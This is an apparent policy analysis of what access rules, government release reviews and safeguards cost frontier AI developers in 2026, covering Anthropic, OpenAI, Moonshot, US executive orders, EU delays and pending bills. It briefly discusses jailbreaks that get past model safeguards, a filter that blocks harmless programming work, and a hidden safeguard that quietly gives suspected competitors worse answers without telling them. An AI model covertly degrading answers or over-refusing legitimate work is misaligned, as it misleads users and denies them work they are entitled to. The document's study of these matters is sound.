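Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic evidently decided the extra risk from these customers was tolerable for a few months. For them, at least, the burden of the original rule may have outweighed its benefits.

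### Developers who publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights loses control of the copies, so it has to remove a dangerous ability before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking cyberattack material out of the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The filtering therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement.

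The safeguard was meant to lower the model's hacking score, so the 9.5-point drop is not a drawback. The drawback would be any loss of other skills, such as defending networks or fixing ordinary software, which a hacking test does not measure separately. The test also does not show how much Moonshot spent on sorting the data, or whether any customers left.

The score also doesn't show that the ability is permanently gone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that a user can restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or including the knowledge in a request. It adds that removing everything with a possible harmful use would make a model far less useful in science, medicine and security.

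Filtering the training data adds nothing to the cost of each answer, whereas a hosted classifier has to run on every request. But hosted filters are much easier to correct. Anthropic could narrow its biology filter for every user in August, while Moonshot, an open-weight developer, would have to train and publish a new version, which people might not switch to. An open-weight developer also can't offer vetted defenders an equivalent of Mythos unless it keeps a second, unfiltered model on its own servers. Closed developers sometimes limit training too, as Anthropic did when it excluded cybersecurity tasks from the training of Opus 5.

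### Anthropic's release pause

By late 2026, Anthropic would no longer rely on a wide margin for its next models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a November 30 essay in which Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also delayed its own staff's full use of one model.

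Amodei called these delays costly but gave no figure. To estimate the cost, we would need to know how much extra profit the delayed models would have earned each week, how long the delays lasted, and how many customers moved to a rival in the meantime. As in June, customers could use older models instead, which limits the loss.

The six-week delay in the headlines is a separate measure, which postpones the training of Anthropic's next model to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. At the Commerce Department's rate of $118 an hour, 100 people working full-time cost about $25 million a year. Anthropic was already paying them, though, so it gives up the model-building they would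 have done, and only some of them will work on misuse filters.

Nolan also reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delays to do serious damage, because it reflects one day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, and the essay included several other announcements.

### What would developers have done anyway?

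Several of these measures protect the developer's business. Fable 5's filters screen for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic calls this a safety problem because the copy may lack safeguards, but a cheap copy would also draw customers away from Anthropic. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping Claude's recorded reasoning. When the change reaches existing accounts, it will affect custom software used by a small number of customers.

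The most clearly commercial safeguard is hidden from users, and its cost to them would be hard to attribute to regulation. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Fable 5 would quietly become less effective for people using it to build competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users wrongly caught by the safeguard would get worse answers without being told, so they would have little reason to appeal.

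Caution can also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he gave the example of the first version of Claude, which Anthropic held back for about six months with "real commercial consequences". He attributed the delay to uncertainty about safety and a reluctance to start a race, not to any rule.

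In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances have left it no other choice.

Timing is better evidence of which burdens the government caused than anyone's stated motives. Anthropic had broad biology filters, 30-day retention and a larger safeguards team before the Commerce Department's order of June 12, so the order did not cause them. It developed the new cybersecurity classifier afterwards, working closely with the government, and that classifier's extra false positives are the burden most likely to have resulted from government action. Without government involvement, Anthropic might still have closed the bypass, perhaps with a filter that interrupted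 fewer programmers.

The November pause is harder to classify. No order required it, but Anthropic had already lost its best model for almost three weeks after officials learned of a weakness in its filters, and it had good reason to avoid a repeat. Marshall and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act has put duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, which gives developers a legal reason to assess risks more formally. Some measures that look like self-protection are therefore responses to regulators, and leaving them all out would understate the cost of access rules.

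## How much delay does government review add?

In summer 2026, OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 models back from the general public for 13 days at the US government's request, the clearest public example so far of a review delaying a frontier model. A leading model earns the most in the weeks before rivals catch up, so even a short delay can cost far more than the paperwork. The government's share of a delay is hard to measure because developers also spend weeks on their own tests and often release models in stages anyway.

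### What a day of waiting costs

By the time a model is ready for review, the developer has already paid for most of it. A simple estimate of what it then loses by waiting is:

cost of delay = days of delay × expected daily margin − margin on sales merely postponed

The expected daily margin is the profit the new model would add each day, after subtracting the cost of the computing that serves it and what the same customers would otherwise spend on the developer's older models. Postponed sales are those the developer still makes after the wait. A company that wants to rewrite an old program may do it a month later, but if someone who would have subscribed in June has to wait until July, the developer loses the June payment.

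Only the days that the review adds should count. Suppose a review takes 30 days and the developer needs the first 10 of them to finish its own tests, so the review adds 20. If the model would have earned an extra $10 million a day, and $60 million of that comes in later instead, the cost is:

20 days × $10 million − $60 million = $140 million

All of these inputs are invented. If 50 engineers were also idle for the 14 working days in that period, their time would cost about $660,000 at the Commerce Department's rate of $118 an hour for a manager. In practice, most would work on something else.

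The daily margin is unlikely to stay constant. If a rival will launch an equally good model 60 days after the planned release, a 20-day delay removes a third of the time in which the developer has the best product and can charge the most for it. Using the average daily margin over the model's whole life would therefore understate the loss. But if the developer also postpones its next model by 20 days, the delayed model stays on sale for as long as planned and recovers some of the lost sales at the end.

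### The voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. He had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

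Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access. The order doesn't say how long partners should then have the model before public release, or how quickly officials must decide whether a model is covered, so the process could take longer than a month. The review could also add almost no delay if the developer hands over a nearly finished version and continues its own testing in the meantime. Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting, says frontier labs had pushed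 for 14 days when the White House was drafting the earlier version of the order. With the invented margin above, the 16 extra days would be worth up to $160 million.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the next day that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting about the framework that day, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A developer outside the group doesn't know how much time to allow for a review, so it may plan a later launch than necessary.

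### GPT-5.6's restricted start

OpenAI had to go through a review before the framework existed. On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and thought it might need to stagger the release, but it did not expect such tight limits.

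The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI began the public release on July 9, after the administration approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. OpenAI may therefore have spent some of the 13 days fixing real problems.

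The restricted stage would also have been of some use without the government's request, because OpenAI wanted to learn how often its new safeguards blocked legitimate work. It might have started with a small group anyway. But if the models were ready before June 26 and OpenAI was waiting for officials, the true delay was longer than 13 days. The month of earlier meetings doesn't show whether this happened, because OpenAI also spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. OpenAI has not published the margin it expected. For every $1 million of expected margin a day, a 13-day delay would cost at most $13 million, less the margin on any sales that were only postponed.

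The wait also shortened OpenAI's lead. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, offered hosted access immediately and published the weights 11 days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of holding models back. CNBC reported that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with GPT-5.6. On July 16, GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for 7 days, compared with 20 if it had launched publicly on June 26. OpenAI kept some of its advantage after Kimi K3 arrived because some customers would not consider a Chinese model.

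A rival's release also reduces what the government gains from a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that DeepSeek's publication of its R1 model in January 2025 shortened any advantage a US developer could get by withholding a similar model. If officials delay a model so that defenders can fix software flaws first, the defenders have only until attackers can get an adequate substitute.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

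In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software vulnerabilities. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Gold Eagle would also have the White House decide which companies could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the partners for Glasswing and Daybreak, their vetted cybersecurity programmes. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts.

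A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that testing and meetings with its experts are voluntary. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official said.

The executive order fits parts of both accounts. It has the clearinghouse coordinate searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but gives it no power over who may use a model. It also invites developers to choose early partners with the government. An official who helps choose them may in practice be able to veto a partner, especially if the developer fears an export order like Anthropic's.

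The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Next Web makes a narrower criticism, that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge a review whose benchmarks and thresholds are secret. The GPT-5.6 case gives both criticisms some support, since OpenAI complied with a request it disliked. But a developer may also decide that cooperating is the quickest route to a broad release, which is the reason OpenAI gave.

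The cost of the delay depends more on whether the developer would have launched sooner without the review than on whether the review was voluntary. The legal status matters more when something goes wrong. A developer in a voluntary process has no formal refusal to appeal, and the order sets no deadline for officials to give a final answer. Approval of partner lists can also cause repeated waits, because the developer may need officials' approval each time it wants to add a customer.

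### Delayed releases in the EU and UK

Europe has a longer record of late releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with their availability in the United States, 11% of these releases reached the EU late or never, and 7% the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

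Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available, and people in the UK never did, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. People in the EU waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app while that model ranked first, but developers there could use it through the API on the same day as Americans.

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. It attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The 68 cases appear to count a model twice if it was late in both markets. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, particularly its limits on training with personal data. Image, audio and video features seem to have had more trouble than text features.

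This method works best when a regulator intervened publicly or the company gave a specific reason at the time, and less well when a company had several reasons for the delay. A developer that was short of computing power and also unsure about privacy law might launch in the United States first and blame only the law. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and doesn't claim that regulation was the sole cause in all 56 cases.

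The EU had more delays than the UK, which is weak evidence that regulation caused some of them, because a computing shortage could easily have affected both. The two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify them. The EU's many languages could also explain part of the gap.

Delays became less common over time. GovAI found that no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 was late or missing in either market. Developers may have built better compliance teams and had more to gain from selling everywhere, while regulators clarified how the law applied. If so, some of the earlier delay came from learning a new rule and did not recur with later releases.

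GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and weren't enforceable until August 2026, after the data ends.

The percentages cannot go into the cost formula because they count a model that was a week late the same as one that never arrived. They also show when models became available, not how many people used them. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) therefore goes too far when it says the rules were "stalling AI adoption".

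The study also misses most of the delay that US review causes, because it measures delay relative to the US launch. If US officials hold a model back for two weeks and it then launches everywhere on the same day, the measured delay is zero. GovAI notes that in early 2026 developers limited several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations, and suggests that US national security concerns may now restrict European access more than regulation does.

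### How long outside testing takes

Outside evaluators have sometimes had more than 20 business days to test a model before release, sometimes less than a week, and sometimes no access at all (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The UK AI Security Institute and the AI evaluation group Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest of these periods is close to the 30 days in the US order.

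A longer test takes up more of the developer's staff time, because employees have to supervise it, and it can interfere with the release schedule. But evaluators in a hurry are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, or to report one that the model doesn't have. A false alarm could delay a release longer than a careful test would have. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce the burden by following shared standards, which leave less to negotiate, and by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation.

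Government testing was common before the June order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026) and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AI Central, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Calculating any delay would require knowing when each evaluation ended and when the developer was otherwise ready to launch.

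The centre's staffing could matter as much as the length of each test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed system of release checks, warns that the agency would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The four companies in GovAI's data together averaged about 47 releases a year. If each release needed a 30-day review, about four reviews would be under way at any time, and more when several companies launched together. Most releases would probably fall below the threshold for a covered model, but a small agency could still develop a queue, which would add a wait before the 30-day review began.

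### Bills that would require approval

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills or drafts in Congress that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

| Proposal | Is approval needed before release? | What else could slow a release | Status on December 4, 2026 |
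|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | A refusal | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | No, but the government could block a model | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No, but the government could block a model | Evaluations | Proposed in the House |
| June 2 framework | Officially no | Up to 30 days of government access | Complete, but unpublished |

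For developers, the main difference between a law that requires approval and one that only lets the regulator block a model is that a slow regulator delays the launch only when approval is required. As an illustration, if approval took 30 days for each of ten models, the total delay would be 300 days, while blocking one of the ten for 60 days would add only 60. The advantage of the blocking law disappears if cautious developers wait for informal clearance anyway.

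According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. A law of this kind might even shorten the wait if it set a deadline for decisions and allowed appeals. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so testing could begin before a model is finished. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It relied on independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, and aimed to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

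Other proposals focus on stopping models the government considers unsafe. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

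None of the three main proposals was law as of December 4. Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

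## What do developers report about the burden, and how reliable are their reports?

Developers often complain about access rules but seldom say how much the rules cost them. One of the few dollar figures comes from an Anthropic executive, who expected the company to lose "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies, a restriction Anthropic had adopted voluntarily. Claims about the burden are easier to believe when they go against the speaker's interest, or when the company has spent money as if they were true.

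### Anthropic's warning about new releases

On the night it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic warned that the standard behind the order would "essentially halt" new releases by every frontier developer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's understanding was that officials had acted on a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for one kind of task. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently prevent all narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to recall a model, every model on the market would have to be recalled.

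The conclusion holds only if officials used that standard and would apply it to every developer. Anthropic was partly guessing at the standard, because the letter gave no details and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Officials do not seem to have applied it to every developer, since OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 from a restricted release to general sale less than a month later. The warning is a reasonable criticism of a one-jailbreak standard, but it was a poor forecast of what the government would do.

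David Sacks, the investor President Trump had picked as his AI adviser, thought the burden was small. According to FutureSearch, he said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the jailbreak and that the problem was "easily resolved". Anthropic had a fix within 18 days, which partly supports him. But the fix, a new classifier, interrupted harmless programming work more often and targeted one technique. Anthropic expects people to find others, so under a strict standard it would soon face the same problem again.

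In the same statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This is consistent with its warning, because Anthropic objected to the order's rationale and procedure, not to the government's power to block releases. On June 30, Anthropic went further and asked for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers".

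It was also drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. Officials using such a scale might not have issued the June order, since Anthropic rated the reported jailbreak as minor. But they would have reason to check the scale carefully, because it would be used to judge the companies writing it.

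Anthropic did not put a dollar amount on the burden in either of its June statements. It came closest by mentioning the thousands of hours that officials, outside testers and its own teams spent attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. At the Commerce Department's rate of $118 an hour for a manager, 5,000 hours would cost $590,000. But only some of the hours were Anthropic's, and all of them came before the order.

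### The cost of refusing Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half Chinese-owned. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) attributes an estimate of the lost revenue to an unnamed executive who spoke to the Financial Times. According to The Decoder, the restriction also covered companies that used Claude through a cloud service, and the executive expected some of the lost business to go to competitors. OpenAI had begun blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, although Semafor called Anthropic's restriction the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's new step was to refuse Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

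The figure is a forecast, not a measured loss, and neither account gives the period it covers. If it means $250 million a year, it was about 5% of the annual revenue rate of more than $5 billion that Anthropic had just announced. It would be only 0.4% of the $65 billion annual rate that Axios reported in August 2026, but the excluded customers might have increased their spending too. If they had kept their 5% share, Anthropic would now be giving up about $3.3 billion a year. The true loss is probably lower, partly because Chinese companies have good domestic models.

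Lost profit would also be smaller than lost revenue, and some excluded companies probably kept paying under another name. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company has told investors that third parties got around its controls.

The executive had reasons to make the number look large and reasons to make it look small. A large sacrifice would show officials in Washington that Anthropic took the Chinese threat seriously, while a small one would reassure the investors who had just put $13 billion into the company. "Low hundreds of millions" suits both audiences fairly well. The figure may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to treat it as a rough order of magnitude.

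### What developers have told Congress and regulators

Sam Altman's public position on government approval has changed twice. In May 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two years later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous". In July 2026, after OpenAI had waited for the administration's approval to release GPT-5.6, he described the process as collaborative.

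The three statements concern different systems, and Altman may have changed his mind, but his circumstances had also changed. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors and nobody had drafted a licensing law. By 2025 its competitors were much closer, and in 2026 he still needed officials' goodwill for the next release. His 2025 answer expressed a strong opinion about cost but gave no amount that anyone could check.

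Companies have also described the same rule very differently. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could comply fully with the security standards. Six weeks later he asked the Trump administration to change the rule, because its limits on chips for countries such as Switzerland and India might drive customers there towards Chinese suppliers. The two statements are compatible, since Microsoft could meet the standards and still worry about losing sales.

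Google told the White House in March 2025 that rules of this kind put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the Diffusion Rule "misguided". Anthropic, by contrast, wanted stricter limits on chips. In its comment to the White House that month, it singled out Nvidia's H20, a chip then on sale in China, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

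Each company's view of chip controls fits its business. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have lost customers, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers that need the same chips. Anthropic's support for the controls is therefore weak evidence that they are cheap, since other companies would bear most of the cost. Its later decision to turn away its own Chinese-owned customers is much better evidence that it believes the security argument, because it bore the cost of that decision itself.

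Developers can also complain through trade associations. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, was one of the three groups that told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its 2024 estimate of reporting hours was too low. A joint comment lets members avoid revealing their own costs, but it also makes the complaint hard to test, because an agency cannot compare an association's general objection with any one company's payroll.

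### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic had to describe its legal risks to investors before selling shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

According to Zhou's summary, Anthropic says that its models may fall under the Export Administration Regulations, including the deemed-export rule, and, in limited cases, the State Department's rules on arms exports. Another restriction like June's could last longer or extend to other models.

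Anthropic also admits that its compliance measures have sometimes failed and that it has voluntarily reported its own violations. A company about to sell shares gains nothing by inventing such an admission, so the admission is more credible than a general complaint about regulation. It suggests that even a well-funded developer finds some export rules difficult to follow. But without knowing how many violations there were or which rules were broken, we cannot tell whether the difficulty was in checking model users or in something more routine, such as the paperwork for an equipment shipment.

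The filing describes other restrictions that would create similar work. New laws could require technical access controls and stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 already limits who may receive certain sensitive data. To comply, Anthropic may have to review contracts, renegotiate some, and get suppliers to promise not to pass the data on. Lawyers and purchasing staff would do most of that work, so a budget for identity checks would not cover it.

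Securities filings are a poor source for the total cost of compliance, because US rules require a company to describe the effects of complying with regulation only if they are material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor. If Anthropic spent $50 million a year on access controls, that would be less than 0.1% of revenue at its August rate, and the salaries would be spread across research, legal and support budgets. Lost sales are sometimes easier to isolate. In 2022, Nvidia told investors that a letter from BIS put about $400 million of one quarter's sales to China at risk. It could single out that amount because the letter covered particular chips and countries.

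A better-supported burden for Anthropic is the 30-day data retention policy it introduced with Fable 5. In its June 12 statement, the company said the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and it raised the issue again in its prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the policy among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

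Anthropic exempted some customers from retention, which supports the claim, since it probably wouldn't have done so if no customers minded the policy. The size of the effect is still unknown. Revenue grew by about 45% that quarter, and each percentage point of growth was worth roughly $116 million, so even a modest effect would exceed most estimates of paperwork costs. However, retention was Anthropic's own policy and began before the June order.

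Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety to look more like a normal company. He took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model. If his reading is right, the filing gave investors a poor idea of how much the company would voluntarily give up. But Anthropic might have changed its plans in those five weeks.

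The June order made Anthropic's share sale riskier. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that the company would go public before May 21, 2027 from about 88% to 78%, reasoning that regulators would examine the new risk closely and might ask for more disclosure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, before that deadline, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

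### Penalties for false statements

A developer takes a bigger legal risk by exaggerating in some places than in others.

| Where the claim appears | What US law can do if it is false |
|---|---|
| Prospectus | Investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them; wilful falsehood is a crime |
| Company statement, essay or interview | Securities fraud law applies if the company knowingly or recklessly misleads investors |
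| Comment on a proposed rule | Knowingly giving a federal agency a false material fact is a crime, with up to five years in prison |
| Testimony to Congress | Perjury if the witness is under oath; false-statement law can also cover unsworn testimony in a committee's investigation |
| Application for an export licence | Fines, prison, or losing the right to export |

These laws work much better on factual claims than on predictions. If a company says it spent $3 million on identity checks last year, an investigator can check the invoices. But prosecutors could hardly prove that a company lied when it said a rule would devastate the industry, because that is an opinion. Most statements about the burden of access rules are also predictions, because the rules are new or have not taken effect. These laws give especially little assurance about the estimate of revenue lost from Chinese-owned companies,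 which is a prediction made anonymously.

The penalties also distort what companies disclose. Shareholders may sue if a prospectus leaves out a danger that later materialises, whereas listing one more danger has almost no downside. Lawyers therefore include nearly everything, and readers can infer little about how likely a risk is from its inclusion. Disclosures of past events are more informative, which is another reason to take Anthropic's admission of noncompliance seriously.

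California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law that took effect in January 2026, adds fines for developers that make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It has no equivalent penalty for misleading statements about the cost of regulation, so developers risk much less by exaggerating how expensive a safeguard would be.

### Do fixed costs weigh more on small developers?

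Some compliance costs are nearly the same for every company, whatever it earns. For example, keeping one person on duty around the clock to receive jailbreak reports costs about $1 million a year at the Commerce Department's wage.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 1% |
| $500 million | 0.2% |
| $65 billion | 0.0015% |

The cost of identity checks grows with the number of users, because a contractor charges for each check. At $1 a check, a developer with 100,000 users pays $100,000, and one with 100 million users pays $100 million. If both earn the same amount per user, the checks take the same share of their earnings, apart from any discount the larger developer can negotiate. Small companies are therefore at the greatest disadvantage in work that does not grow with the number of users, such as interpreting a rule, negotiating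 with officials and staffing an emergency team.

Recent state laws take developers' size into account. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. If these duties cost a developer just above that threshold an extra $2 million a year, it would spend 0.4% of its revenue on them, which is unlikely to make it limit its growth. However, these laws mainly require safety plans and incident reports, and do not tell developers whom to deny access.

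In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to hold back its competitors. The charge is plausible in general, because rules with high fixed costs favor the companies that can most easily pay them. But Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, whose threshold spares start-ups most of the work. Its later request for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers is more suspect, because the same duty would cost a smaller developer a larger share of its revenue.

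The export rules that restrict access have no revenue threshold, so BIS can send an "is informed" letter to a company of any size. A start-up that received an order like Anthropic's would have the same few hours to obey it. It might find it easier to identify its users, with a few thousand customers instead of hundreds of millions. But a start-up with only one model would have nothing else to sell while that model was offline, whereas Anthropic still had Opus.

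Thresholds based on computing protect most small companies, but not all. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in training, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that can raise that much can probably also afford a compliance team, even if it has barely begun to earn revenue. China's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters is similar and would cover Moonshot, which is far smaller than Alibaba.

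### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes its weights cannot exclude anyone from using them afterwards, so a strict access rule would in practice stop it from publishing. In July 2026, with the US government considering a ban on Chinese open models, Microsoft organised an open letter in defence of open weights. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed by August 2, including Nvidia, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI. Fortune (2026) also names Meta and the AI search company Perplexity.

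Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military systems. The signatories argue that closed models are not automatically safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They accept that companies should not unlawfully extract the abilities of closed models, but want the government to address this with targeted rules rather than "sweeping restrictions" on techniques that many developers use.

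Many of the signatories would profit from such a policy. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, so free models increase demand for what they sell. Perplexity needs models to build its product on. These interests don't refute the letter, but they make its 235 signatures weaker evidence than 235 independent assessments would be.

OpenAI is a more interesting signatory because it competes with the Chinese models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that "having more models is a good thing", though according to Fortune he never directly said he opposed a ban. In March 2025, OpenAI had urged the US government to seek bans on some Chinese-made models in allied countries, citing privacy and security risks. It has since released open-weight models, which a broad restriction on open weights could also have affected, so its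 support for the letter is only partly against its own interest.

Most of the cost of a rule against publishing open weights would not appear in the developer's own accounts. People download open weights free of charge, so a company forced to stop publishing them might report almost no lost revenue and might even gain paying API customers. The loss would fall on businesses and researchers who run the models on their own machines. They would have to pay for hosted access, or do without the models if they could not send their data to another company.

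## Did predicted costs come true when other industries faced similar rules?

Regulators have overestimated the total cost of a rule more often than they have underestimated it, and a few forecasts have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. Most of the evidence concerns pollution and workplace safety rules. Researchers have measured some costs of rules that are closer to access controls, such as customer identification in banking, but have rarely compared those costs with a forecast.

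### Forecasts compared with results

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, most of them US environmental or workplace safety rules. A forecast counted as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it. By that standard, the agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

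The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did better on unit costs, such as the cost per plant or per tonne of pollution removed, which they overestimated about as often as they underestimated. Their totals were too high mainly because they multiplied a reasonable unit cost by too large a quantity. For example, OSHA greatly overestimated the number of workers affected by a rule on cotton dust (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999). Employers also spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, but mainly because compliance was incomplete, so the low total doesn't show that the rule was easy to meet.

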